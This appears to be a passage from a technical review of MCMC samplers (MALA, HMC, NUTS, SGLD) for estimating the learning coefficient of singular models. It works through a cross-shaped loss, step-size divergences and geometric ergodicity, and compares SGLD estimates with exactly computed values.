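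The substitution v = −log(2nβw₂²) shows how the cross resembles the funnel. Given v, the variance of w₁ is 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which is almost exactly e^v when v is well below zero. The arm at w₂ = 1 corresponds to v = −7.6, deep in the funnel's neck. The width of the cross levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit as the funnel's does, and v is almost uniformly distributed along the arms rather than normally distributed. But a sampler with one fixed step size has the same difficulty with both.

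Chok notes that a step size that is stable at v = −4 is wastefully small at v = 4, where the funnel is 55 times wider. Similarly, the cross is 45 times wider at its centre than at w₂ = 1. According to *Incorporating Local Step-Size Adaptivity into the No-U-Turn Sampler using Gibbs Self Tuning* (2024), no fixed step size lets NUTS explore both halves of the funnel stably and efficiently, even though each holds half the probability.

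Funnels are best known from hierarchical models, in which one parameter sets the scale of several others. Chok points out that with enough data the posterior of such a model may become approximately normal, which makes the funnel harmless. More data does not have this effect on the cross, because the curvature at w₂ = 1 grows in proportion to nβ. With a million examples, the centre is 380 times wider than the arm at that point.

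### What a fixed step size does

The stability limit in the table comes from the leapfrog update. In a quadratic direction with curvature κ, one leapfrog step multiplies the position and momentum by a fixed matrix with determinant 1 and trace 2 − h²κ. When the step size h is below 2/√κ, both its eigenvalues have absolute value 1 and the motion stays bounded, but above that limit one eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value and the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Neal derives the limit from the same matrix.

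The step size h = 0.1 works well near the centre of the cross, but at w₂ = 1 it is more than twice the limit. Suppose a trajectory starts there with w₁ = 0.022, one standard deviation from the middle of the arm, and with momentum 1 across the arm and 0 along it. One leapfrog step takes w₁ to −0.10, between four and five standard deviations out on the other side. The energy error is about 48, so the acceptance probability is about e^(−48).

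A chain in the outer arm would therefore stay at the same point for an extremely long time. The accept-reject test preserves the target, so in the long run the chain must spend the right fraction of its time in each region. If each visit to the arm lasts an enormous number of iterations, visits must be correspondingly rare, and a run of ordinary length may include none. This is why Neal warns that a chain may never enter such a region.

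Experiments on the funnel show the same behaviour. *On randomized step sizes in Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (2026) reports that a million MALA draws from a ten-dimensional funnel failed to explore the neck. In *Delayed rejection Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for sampling multiscale distributions* (2021), HMC covered the mouth at every step size tested, but acceptance fell in the neck, and past a sharp cutoff HMC could not sample. Reaching the neck required a step size of about 0.01, far below the best value for the mouth. *Implicit Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Sampling Multiscale Distributions* (2019) used a hand-tuned step size of 0.003 for an 11-dimensional funnel.

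Missing the arms of the cross makes λ̂ too low. Given w₂, the average of nβL is nβw₂²/κ. This is zero at w₂ = 0 but already 0.476 at w₂ = 0.1 and 0.4998 at w₂ = 1. By symmetry, the average is very close to 0.5 in the outer part of every arm, so the lower values all come from the middle of the cross. Now suppose a chain samples perfectly inside the square where its step size is stable, but never leaves it:

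| Step size h | Stable while both parameters are below | Probability outside this square | Average of nβL inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 40% | 0.317 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 15% | 0.370 |
| 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.5% | 0.390 |

The average over the whole posterior is 0.390. The first two averages are approximate because a real chain would not stop exactly at the edge of the square. The acceptance rate would look normal in all three cases.

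Starting at w* makes this mistake more likely, because the limit is largest at the origin. If Hoffman and Gelman's initial search for a step size starts there at h = 1, with momentum 1 in each direction, it stops at 0.125, almost three times the limit at w₂ = 1. The later adaptation will lower h further only if the chain has enough rejections, which may not happen if it stays near the centre.

A small enough step solves the stability problem but slows movement along the arm. At h = 0.02, HMC takes 79 leapfrog steps to complete a quarter of an oscillation at the arm's curvature, and MALA needs about 5,000 steps to cover the same distance.

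Even then, most HMC trajectories that head out along an arm turn back before reaching the tip. As the arm narrows, w₁ oscillates faster, and the energy of this oscillation rises in proportion to its frequency. Between w₂ = 0.3 and w₂ = 1 the frequency rises from 13.5 to 44.7, so a typical energy of 1 becomes 3.3. The extra 2.3 must come from the motion along the arm, whose average kinetic energy is only 0.5. A trajectory reaches the tip only if it starts with unusually low energy across the arm or unusually high energy along it. Shrinking the step size does not change this, so sampling the arms well requires many fresh momentum draws.

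### What a perfect sampler returns

The normalising constant of the posterior, Z = ∫exp(−U), has an exact formula for this loss:

Z = √(π/(nβ)) · e^a · K₀(a), with a = γ²/(8nβ).

K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind, a standard special function that grows like −log a as a approaches zero. Differentiating log Z with respect to nβ gives minus the average loss. Since the derivative of K₀ is −K₁, where K₁ is the next function in the same family, the exact expectation of the estimator is

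λ̂ = 1/2 + a − a·K₁(a)/K₀(a).

At nβ = 1,000, a is 0.000125, K₀(a) is 9.10 and a·K₁(a) is almost exactly 1, so λ̂ = 0.390. With a million examples, λ̂ = 0.425. MALA, HMC and NUTS all converge to these values, so running them longer would not correct the estimates. On the smaller dataset, even a perfect sampler would return an estimate 22% below the true learning coefficient.

For small a the formula simplifies to

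λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/( log(nβ/γ²) + 2.20 ).

The logarithm makes convergence slow. Bringing λ̂ within 0.05 of the true value takes about 1.1 billion examples, and bringing it within 0.01 takes more than 10^44.

The exact answer also provides a test for the chain. Integrating by parts shows that the average of w₁·∂U/∂w₁ must equal 1 under the posterior, which gives

λ̂ = (1 − γ·E[w₁²])/2.

At nβ = 1,000 the correct value of E[w₁²] is 0.219, and both formulas give 0.390. For a chain confined to the square for h = 0.1, the first formula would give 0.317 from the average loss, but the second would give 0.48 because the average of w₁² would be only about 0.035. This disagreement shows that the chain is missing part of the posterior. For a general loss, the corresponding test is whether (w − w*)·∇U(w) averages to d, the number of parameters. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a chain trapped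 in one of several well-separated regions can also pass.

### Why the answer is not one half

The shortfall comes from the multiplicity. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that integrals of exp(−N·f) over a bounded region expand in terms of the form N^(−α)·(log N)^(i−1). For the cross, with N = nβ, the leading terms are (nβ)^(−1/2)·log(nβ) and (nβ)^(−1/2). *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) also notes that, in general, a multiplicity of m contributes a factor of (log N)^(m−1).

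The estimator measures how fast log Z falls as log(nβ) increases. The power of nβ contributes λ to this rate, but the logarithmic factor grows and so slows the fall. If Z behaves like (nβ)^(−λ)·(log(nβ) + c)^(m−1), then

λ̂ = λ − (m − 1)/( log(nβ) + c ).

The constant c depends on the region in which the chain can move. For the cross with γ = 1 it is 2.20.

With hard walls at ±1 in both parameters instead of the Gaussian pull, c is 1.96 and λ̂ at nβ = 1,000 is 0.387, almost the same as before. Any boundary at about this distance would produce a similar shortfall. The integral with hard walls is much like the one Lin (2013) uses to introduce the subject in *Singular Learning Theory Part II*, the integral of (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) over the unit square, which has the same singularity.

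The learning coefficient is much easier to estimate when m = 1. For L = w^(2k) without localisation, rescaling w shows that Z is proportional to (nβ)^(−1/(2k)), so λ̂ is exactly 1/(2k) at every sample size. For a quadratic with localisation, the only remaining error is the underestimate from the Gaussian pull, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ) instead of 1/log(nβ).

A closer comparison comes from giving the hidden unit a second input. With incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weight w₃, the loss is w₃²(w₁² + w₂²). The learning coefficient is still 1/2, but the multiplicity drops to 1. The two sets of minima no longer contribute equally, so the logarithm disappears. Setting the outgoing weight to zero leaves two parameters free, while setting both incoming weights to zero leaves only one. The exact averages at γ = 1 are:

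| Loss | λ | m | λ̂ at n ≈ 9,100 | λ̂ at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.247 | 0.250 |
| w₃²(w₁² + w₂²) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.390 | 0.425 |

The third loss has an exact average closer to λ than the fourth, but it may not be easier to sample, because its valleys also narrow away from the centre. A multiplicity of 1 also does not guarantee a small error. For L = w²⁰ with γ = 1 and nβ = 1,000, the exact average is 0.042 instead of λ = 0.05, because the valley is so flat that the Gaussian pull still affects the average. This error shrinks only as (nβ)^(−1/10).

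Readers can create other test cases with the algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026), which computes λ exactly at the origin for any polynomial in two parameters with rational coefficients. A numerical double integral then gives the average that a perfect sampler should return.

Switching to a different estimator does not remove the multiplicity error. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) compares three alternatives. Watanabe's estimator divides the difference between the average total losses at two temperatures by the difference in 1/β. Imai's is β² times the variance of the total loss at a single temperature, which is the limit of Watanabe's as the two temperatures approach each other. On the cross at nβ = 1,000, Imai's estimator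 is exactly 0.378, slightly worse than 0.390. Takio and Suzuki's own estimator keeps the average loss at β = 1/log n but subtracts a different baseline, the loss of the model's averaged predictions on the training data. The multiplicity error remains because it is in the average loss. All three estimators converge to λ, but the proofs guarantee only an error of order 1/√(log n).

### The effect of γ and the choice of minimum

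The exact answer for the cross depends on γ and nβ only through the ratio γ²/(nβ). A tenfold stronger pull therefore has the same effect as reducing nβ by a factor of 100:

| n | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,100 | 0.427 | 0.390 | 0.290 |
| 100,000 | 0.437 | 0.411 | 0.351 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.444 | 0.425 | 0.386 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.459 | 0.450 | 0.435 |

A weaker pull (smaller γ) gives a better target but makes it harder to sample. The arms are typically 1/√γ long, and at that distance they are narrower than the centre by a factor of √(1 + 2nβ/γ²). At n ≈ 9,100 this factor is 447 for γ = 0.1, 45 for γ = 1 and 4.6 for γ = 10. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when chains diverge or drift to a lower loss, and they warn that a larger value can overwhelm the signal from the data. On the cross with 9,100 examples, raising γ from 1 to 10 lowers the exact answer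 by a quarter.

λ̂ also depends on the location of w*. Training is unlikely to stop exactly where the two lines cross, so a more realistic choice is a point further along one of them, such as w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1. Close to this point the loss is approximately w₁², so λ is still 1/2 but the multiplicity is only 1. At nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the exact value of λ̂ is nevertheless only 0.403, because the pull toward w* is weak enough for the posterior to include the crossing, where low losses reduce the average. With γ = 10 the posterior mostly stays away from the crossing, and λ̂ rises to 0.486.

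A stronger pull thus improves the estimate at this minimum but worsens it at the origin. The loss usually increases with distance from w*, so λ̂ normally falls as γ grows. A rise in a well-converged estimate suggests that the weaker pull let the chain reach a flatter region than the one around w*.

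## Divergent trajectories, stuck chains and what can be done about them

A step size that suits the wide part of a singular posterior can be far too large in its narrow parts. NUTS software reports a divergence when a trajectory's energy error passes a fixed limit, usually 1,000. After an error that large, the simulated path no longer follows the true one. On the cross-shaped posterior of the last section, with h = 0.1, the example trajectory that starts at w₂ = 1 has an energy error of about 48 after one leapfrog step and about 34,000 after two.

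Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics that runs NUTS, marks every divergent iteration. *On the Geometric Ergodicity of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Livingstone, Betancourt and colleagues, 2016) explains that Stan also gives a separate warning when a trajectory reaches the maximum number of doublings, which happens when the gradient is too weak to turn it around. A singular posterior can trigger both warnings in one run because it has steep walls and flat floors. Simple MALA and HMC programs often give neither warning. They reject the proposal, and a rejection after an energy error of 34,000 looks the same in the output as one after an error of 2. It is therefore worth recording the energy error of every proposal.

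### Why divergences cluster at the mouth of a narrow region

With h = 0.1, motion across an arm of the cross is stable only while |w₂| is below 0.45. The chain seldom gets past this limit, so most trajectories start inside it. Some then head outward, cross the limit and diverge within a few steps. A plot of the divergent iterations therefore shows a cluster at the mouth of each arm and little beyond it. The cluster marks where the sampler stopped exploring, and the missing probability lies further out.

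Some users delete the divergent draws and average the rest, which makes the estimate worse. After a divergence, NUTS discards only the half of the trajectory that failed and picks the next position from the points it already had, so the draw is usually sound. The sample lacks draws from further along the arm, and deleting draws near the mouth removes the nearest substitutes. For a chain confined to the stable square at h = 0.1, the average of nβL is 0.317 instead of the correct 0.390. In the extreme case where every draw with a parameter above 0.3 came from a divergent iteration, deleting those draws would lower the average to about 0.25.

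A run without divergences is not proof of success either. If the chain never approaches an arm, it has nothing to report.

### How a chain gets stuck

Suppose the chain does reach w₂ = 1, perhaps because it started there. How long does it stay? The answer depends heavily on the length of the trajectory. For a quadratic direction, one can calculate the acceptance probability exactly, averaged over typical positions and momenta. Holding w₂ at 1, with h = 0.1, it is:

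| Leapfrog steps per proposal | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 (MALA) | 1 in 18 |
| 2 | 1 in 320 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 10 | 1 in 3.4 trillion |

Each extra step multiplies the error in position by about 18, so the longer trajectories that make HMC efficient elsewhere trap the chain here. MALA, which takes only one leapfrog step, still moves occasionally at the same step size. Drawing the number of leapfrog steps at random, and sometimes letting it equal 1, therefore helps because the chain can then escape. At h = 0.02, MALA accepts 94% of its proposals at the same place.

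In a plot of the loss against the iteration number, a stuck chain appears as a long horizontal line. The overall acceptance rate may not reveal it, since a chain that accepts 90% of proposals for the first nine tenths of the run and none after that still has an overall rate of 81%. The acceptance rate in blocks of a few hundred iterations is more informative.

A chain can be stuck even when it accepts every proposal. Livingstone and colleagues give the example of two leapfrog steps with h = √2 on a standard normal. Whatever the momentum, a trajectory that starts at w ends at exactly −w with no energy error, so the chain alternates between these two points forever and the loss never changes. The problem arises from this particular step size, and using a random number of steps prevents it. Durmus, Moulines and Saksman (2017), in *On the convergence of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, show that under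 mild conditions on U, HMC with a fixed number of steps can also reach every region.

### Fast-growing gradients

The problems described so far come from narrow arms at a moderate distance from w*. A related problem occurs much further out, and most of the convergence theory is about that one.

With the earlier one-parameter loss U(w) = w⁴ and ε = 0.25, a Langevin step without noise sends w to w − 0.5w³. From w = 2 it lands on −2. From any larger value it lands farther from zero than it started. For example, 2.5 goes to −5.3, then to about 70, then to about −169,000. A noise draw of about three standard deviations is enough to carry the unadjusted chain past 2 from an ordinary position, so it typically diverges within a few thousand steps.

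Unadjusted Langevin chains can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite several earlier results on this, including examples by Mattingly and colleagues in which the chain diverges at every step size. Deep linear networks are at risk because their loss has degree 2N in the weights. The output is a product of N weight matrices, and squaring the error doubles the degree. Hitchcock and Hoogland's lemma to this effect holds with probability one, because the leading terms could vanish only if the random inputs were degenerate, for example all zero.

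The gradient is linear with one layer but cubic with two. Convergence proofs for SGLD usually assume either that the gradient changes at a bounded rate (a global Lipschitz condition) or that a function with bounded second derivatives controls the gradient's growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that both assumptions fail with more than one layer (N > 1). The Gaussian pull does not help, because it adds only a linear term to the gradient.

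The Metropolis test keeps MALA from diverging as the unadjusted chain does, but MALA can get stuck instead. If it starts the quartic example at w = 2.5, it proposes a point near −5.3, where U is about 800 instead of 39, and rejects it. A proposal lands close enough to the minimum to be accepted only if the noise draw is above about 5.6 standard deviations. MALA therefore accepts about one proposal in a hundred million and stays at 2.5.

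### Geometric ergodicity

Mathematicians describe this failure as a lack of geometric ergodicity. A chain is geometrically ergodic if its distance from the target after T iterations is at most

M(w)·ρ^T,

where ρ is a constant below 1 and M(w) depends only on the starting point. The distance here is total variation, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that the chain and the target give to any region. For reversible chains, a group that includes MALA and standard HMC, geometric ergodicity also guarantees a central limit theorem: the error of any average with finite variance becomes normally distributed and shrinks as 1/√T. The usual standard errors rely on this theorem. Without geometric ergodicity the averages still converge to the right values, but there is no such general guarantee about how fast, or about the standard errors.

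Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, studied one-dimensional densities whose tails look like exp(−α|w|^r). The continuous-time Langevin process converges exponentially fast if and only if r is at least 1. Its discrete-time approximation may not converge at all, and the Metropolis-adjusted version (MALA) can fail to converge exponentially even where the continuous process does. One such case is light tails, with r > 2, which includes the quartic (r = 4).

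Livingstone and colleagues prove that HMC does no better than MALA on the same class of densities. HMC is also geometrically ergodic for r between 1 and 2, provided the step is small enough when r = 2, but not for r below 1 or above 2. More leapfrog steps may speed up convergence, but they cannot make a chain geometrically ergodic if it isn't already.

Their general result in favour of HMC has three groups of conditions. The number of leapfrog steps must be random, with some chance of a single step and no extremely long trajectories. Far from the centre, the gradient must point broadly inwards and keep growing, but no faster than linearly. HMC must also accept inward proposals with probability approaching 1. The random number of steps is partly a convenience for the proof, and Durmus and colleagues also treat a fixed number.

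Their negative result covers targets where the ratio of the gradient's size to |w| goes to infinity in every direction. To rule out wild oscillations, the corrected version of the theorem also requires that tripling the distance from the origin at least triples the gradient's size, and that U keeps rising fast enough with distance. Each leapfrog step then moves the chain several times further out, and the acceptance probability falls to zero as the starting point moves away from the origin.

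Singular losses often fall outside this theorem because their gradients do not grow faster than linearly in every direction. On the cross, for example, the gradient along either axis is only γ times the distance. But the proof rests on a more general criterion that still applies, namely that a Metropolis chain cannot be geometrically ergodic if its rejection probability comes arbitrarily close to 1. Starting MALA at w₁ = w₂ = t shows that this happens on the cross. For large t, the gradient there is proportional to t³, so the proposal lands at a distance proportional to t³. The Gaussian pull alone gives that point an energy proportional to t⁶, while the starting energy is proportional to t⁴, so the rejection probability approaches 1 as t grows.

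The same argument works for a deep linear network with N layers. In most directions the gradient grows as t^(2N−1), so the proposal's energy grows at least as t^(4N−2), which is faster than the starting energy's t^(2N) whenever N > 1. The criterion and the degree-2N lemma therefore imply that MALA with a fixed step is not geometrically ergodic on any linear network with two or more layers, however strong the localisation.

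NUTS is harder to analyse because its trajectory length depends on the position. Livingstone and colleagues studied an idealised version in one dimension that solves the motion exactly and stops at a random point of its orbit. This version is geometrically ergodic for every r > 0, but they warn that the result for r > 2 is an artefact of the exact solution and would disappear with leapfrog steps.

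This should worry someone estimating λ less than it first appears. On the quartic, the target probability beyond |w| = 2 is about 4 in a billion, so a corrected chain that starts at w* will almost never enter that region. Bou-Rabee and Hairer showed that MALA with a small enough step gives useful averages for quantities concentrated in the centre of such a target, and Livingstone and colleagues expect the same of HMC. The average loss near a minimum is such a quantity. A bad starting point is a real danger, but it is easy to see in the output and to fix.

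The arms of the cross are different, because more than a third of the probability lies where one parameter exceeds 0.5. A theorem about infinitely distant points does not help much there, whether it proves or disproves convergence. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that theorists should study sampling near a single degenerate minimum, and describe the lack of guarantees for it as an open problem.

### ReLU networks

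ReLU networks pose another difficulty, even without a narrow valley or a distant start, because their loss has kinks wherever a hidden unit switches on or off for some training example. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) prove in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* that HMC remains correct despite the kinks, because the leapfrog steps are still reversible and preserve volume as long as the program always uses the same value for the derivative at zero. However, the kinks lower the acceptance rate.

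A leapfrog step uses the gradients at its two ends, which amounts to assuming that the gradient changes evenly in between. At a kink it jumps instead. If the path crosses one kink at time t₁ within a step of length h, the energy error is approximately

(h/2 − t₁) · p·(g⁺ − g⁻),

where p is the momentum halfway through the step and g⁻ and g⁺ are the gradients of U just before and just after the kink. The error vanishes if the crossing happens exactly halfway, and Dinh and colleagues show that near-halfway crossings are rare.

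For U = |w|, the formula is exact. The gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0, so with h = 0.1, p = 1 and a crossing at t₁ = 0.02, the error is 0.06. If the step is ten times smaller and crosses zero at the same fraction of its length, the error is 0.006. On a smooth loss, the error of one step is proportional to h³, so the same reduction in h would make it a thousand times smaller.

Over a trajectory of fixed duration, the total error is proportional to the step size h instead of h². For a target with d independent parameters whose log-densities are piecewise linear, Dinh and colleagues find that the step size must shrink as d^(−1/2) instead of d^(−1/4), so going from 100 to 10,000 parameters divides it by 10 instead of about 3. The optimal acceptance rate drops from 0.651 to about 0.45, and any rate from 0.4 to 0.75 is reasonable. These figures are rough guides for a real network, because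 its parameters are not independent and nobody knows how the number of kinks along a trajectory grows with the network's size.

Their first experiment fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50 units to 100 points from a noisy cosine curve. They collected 2,000 draws after 100 warm-up iterations and repeated each run five times. The average acceptance rates were:

| Step size h | Sigmoid, 200 steps | Sigmoid, 1,000 steps | ReLU, 200 steps | ReLU, 1,000 steps |
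|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.933 | 0.897 |
| 0.0010 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.652 | 0.527 |
| 0.0015 | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.160 | 0.030 |
| 0.0020 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.083 | 0.000 |

Longer trajectories have practically no effect on acceptance for networks with smooth sigmoid units, as the theory of leapfrog steps on smooth targets predicts. For ReLU networks, they lower acceptance at every step size because the errors at the kinks accumulate. At each network's best acceptance rate, the sigmoid network was more than four times as efficient as the ReLU network. Leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, did about as badly as ordinary ReLU units. When Dinh and colleagues varied the architecture, wide networks had lower acceptance rates than deep ones with the same number of parameters.

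A second experiment predicted age from 167 photographs of faces. Averaged over all step sizes, acceptance was 0.55 for the sigmoid network and 0.22 for the ReLU network, and the ReLU network's test error was twice as high. At each network's best acceptance rate, the test errors were almost identical. So HMC can sample a ReLU network, but the step size must be smaller, and choosing it badly does much more harm. Both datasets were tiny, and neither experiment estimated a learning coefficient or used a localised posterior, so it is unknown how much ReLU activations would worsen λ̂.

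### Smaller steps and gentler gradients

The obvious remedy is to reduce the step size, which works very well in distant tails but less well in narrow arms. On the quartic, a Langevin step overshoots beyond a threshold of 1/h, so halving h moves the threshold from 2 to 4, beyond which the target's probability is below 10^(−100). On the cross, halving h doubles the distance the chain can reach along an arm, but doubles the number of leapfrog steps for a trajectory of the same length and quadruples the number of MALA steps.

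With NUTS, people usually reduce the step size indirectly by raising the target acceptance rate, for example from 0.8 to 0.99. This does not help if the warm-up stays near the centre, so some chains should start further along the valley. A more direct check is to set the step size h by hand and halve it until λ̂ stops changing. On the cross, halving h from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the estimate from 0.317 to 0.370, which would show that h = 0.1 is too large.

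Roberts and Tweedie discuss a truncated version of MALA, which caps the size of the gradient in the proposal. With a cap of 4 in the quartic example, the proposal from 2.5 has mean 2.0 instead of −5.3, and the chain returns to the centre step by step. The acceptance test also uses the capped proposal, so the target distribution stays the same. Even with the cap, MALA will reject most proposals in a narrow arm if the noise in each step is several times the arm's width.

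Delayed-rejection HMC tries again with a smaller step after a rejection, so it computes extra gradients only where they are needed, but each retry complicates the acceptance test. Implicit integrators, which solve an equation for the end point of each step, can remain stable at step sizes where leapfrog fails, but solving that equation in a large network may take many gradient evaluations.

### A mass matrix, new coordinates or a local metric

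A constant mass matrix does not help with the cross. By symmetry, both parameters have the same variance, 0.219, and their correlation is zero, so the adapted matrix is a multiple of the identity. Using it is equivalent to changing the step size.

New coordinates can remove the problem completely. For the cross with γ = 1 and nβ = 1,000, let

w₂ = sinh(s)/√2000 and w₁ = z/cosh(s).

The volume factor of this change happens to be constant, and the negative log-density becomes

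U = z²/2 + sinh²(s)/4000.

The new parameters z and s are independent. The first is standard normal, and the second is almost uniform between about −4 and 4, with smooth edges. The largest stable leapfrog step at w₂ = 2 rises from 0.022 to 0.71. The loss simplifies to nβL = z²·tanh²(s)/2, whose average is 0.390, as it should be. In general, the density must include the volume factor, or the chain will sample a different posterior.

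This success is hard to repeat for a real network. Choosing these coordinates required knowing exactly where the valleys lie and how fast they narrow, which is close to knowing λ already. The standard way to calculate λ exactly is also a change of coordinates, called a resolution of singularities, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the problem intractable in general. Reparametrisation is most useful for small test models and known symmetries.

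A position-dependent metric is meant to achieve the same effect automatically by adapting the mass matrix to the local curvature. Livingstone and colleagues note that for exp(−α|w|^r), using the second derivative as the metric is equivalent to replacing |w| by |w|^(r/2), which gives Gaussian tails for every r. For the quartic, the new variable is w² with the sign of w.

But the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, so the density of the new variable becomes infinite there. A singular minimum always has a direction where this happens, and the metric needs an added constant to prevent it. On the cross, the matrix of second derivatives also has a negative eigenvalue when w₁ and w₂ are equal and larger than about 0.022, so it cannot serve as a metric without further changes. Simulating the motion also requires an implicit integrator. This requirement and the cubic growth in computation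 mentioned earlier restrict the method to small models.

### Stronger localisation and exchange between temperatures

Raising γ is the easiest remedy to apply. It shortens the arms, so the chain doesn't need to travel as far into them. At a typical distance along an arm, the largest stable step on the cross is 0.045 for γ = 1 and 0.14 for γ = 10. But raising γ also changes the target, and the exact value of λ̂ falls from 0.390 to 0.290. A sampler that seems to work better after the increase may be accurately estimating a less useful quantity. SGLD and the exact sampler can be compared at the higher γ only if both use it.

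Exchange between temperatures leaves the target alone. It runs several chains at once, each with its own β, and from time to time proposes to swap the positions of two neighbouring chains. If the chains have inverse temperatures β₁ and β₂ and positions w and v, the acceptance probability is

min( 1, exp( (β₁ − β₂)·n·(L_n(w) − L_n(v)) ) ).

The Gaussian pull cancels if γ is the same for both chains. The valleys are wider at a smaller β, so a chain run there moves more freely and can pass its position to the colder chains. On the cross, the arms at w₂ = 1 are ten times as wide for nβ = 10 as for nβ = 1,000, and a step of h = 0.1 is stable there at nβ = 10.

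Kenji Nagata and Sumio Watanabe studied this method for singular models in 2008. The learning coefficient λ determines how closely the temperatures must be spaced. If m = 1, the total excess loss at each temperature approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape λ. The average acceptance rate of a swap then depends only on λ and the ratio of the two values of β, so the temperatures should form a geometric sequence. With a ratio of 2, the chains accept 78% of swaps when λ = 1/2, but fewer than one in a thousand when λ = 50.

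Covering a thousandfold range of β with a swap acceptance rate near 40% takes about four chains for a model with λ = 1/2 and about 39 for one with λ = 50. The number grows roughly with the square root of λ, and every chain must calculate full-data gradients. Hot chains may also move to other minima if γ is weak, which would make the estimate less local. Swaps don't change the coldest chain's step size, so if h is too large for the arm where a swap has put that chain, it barely moves until the next swap.

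## How the estimates compare with SGLD and with known values

Researchers have studied how much SGLD's bias matters in practice by running SGLD and an asymptotically exact sampler on the same network, and by running SGLD on models whose learning coefficient mathematicians have calculated.

### MALA and SGLD on the same ReLU network

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs. That makes 850 parameters if every unit has a bias. They drew the true parameters w* from a normal distribution and the inputs from a uniform one, and used the network's outputs as labels. Both samplers used the same w*, β = 1/log n and step size ε = 10⁻⁵. SGLD used minibatches of 32 and γ = 1. The datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples.

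MALA and SGLD gave almost identical estimates at every dataset size. SGLD was much faster, and its advantage grew with the dataset, as expected, because with 100,000 examples each MALA step processes 3,125 times as many examples as an SGLD step. Lau and colleagues report a similar experiment in an appendix and also conclude that SGLD is as accurate as a sampler that uses full-data gradients.

The result is good evidence that minibatches did little harm on this network, but weaker evidence that the estimates were right. Nobody has calculated λ for the network, so the two samplers could share an undetected error. Furman and Lau acknowledge that the accuracy of SGLD on nonlinear networks will stay uncertain until mathematicians can derive the true values. They tested only one small architecture.

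The samplers could share an error caused by the step size. The description of the experiment gives no chain length, so suppose that each chain started at w* and ran for 10,000 steps. In a direction where nβ times the curvature of the loss is 1, the correct contribution to λ̂ at γ = 1 is 0.25. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, the SGLD and MALA estimates would agree, but both would have reached only about 0.045. MALA would still have accepted nearly every proposal.

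The labels also made the comparison unusually easy for SGLD. The true network produced them without noise, which keeps the minibatch noise small near w*. A linear regression with one parameter shows how much this matters. Take 100,000 examples, uniform inputs centred on zero, a loss with curvature 1, and the same step size and minibatch size as in the experiment. The long-run contribution to λ̂ is then:

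| Labels | SGLD | MALA |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| As much noise as the model assumes | 3.5 | 0.50 |

These figures come from the variance formulas for a quadratic, not from the experiment. They suggest that the same comparison could have turned out very differently with noisy labels. A network rarely fits every label exactly on real data, so the agreement that Furman and Lau found is not a reason to trust SGLD with small minibatches there.

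### SGLD against exact values in two-parameter networks

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used their exact algorithm to check SGLD on polynomial networks, whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power r, the activation degree. Every layer uses the same 2 × 2 weight matrix, with θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁² in the top row and θ₁² and θ₂² in the bottom row, so the network has two parameters at any depth. They estimated λ at the origin, where the network outputs zero and fits the data perfectly.

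They ran five SGLD chains of 10,000 steps for each network, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. For activation degree 2 the results were:

| Depth | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 = 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD underestimated the learning coefficient in every run that finished. For activation degree 3, its estimates were about 57% too low at depths 2 and 3, and 63% too low at depth 4. For degree 4, they were 38% too low at depth 2 and 47% too low at depth 3. SGLD failed numerically on the three largest networks (degree 3 at depth 5, and degree 4 at depths 4 and 5). Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that SGLD is sensitive to its settings and that they used the same ones throughout, so better tuning might have reduced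 these errors.

On a quadratic, a large step size and noisy minibatches both raise λ̂, so estimates that are always too low point instead to chains that are too short or a Gaussian pull that is too strong for such flat losses.

The shape of the loss supports this explanation. On the line θ₂ = −θ₁, the top left entry of the weight matrix is zero and the remaining entries are all proportional to θ₁². For activation degree 2, the loss along this line is proportional to θ₁⁴ at depth 1, θ₁¹² at depth 2 and θ₁¹²⁴ at depth 5. At each of these depths, λ is 3 divided by the exponent. A chain has to travel further in a deeper network before the loss rises noticeably.

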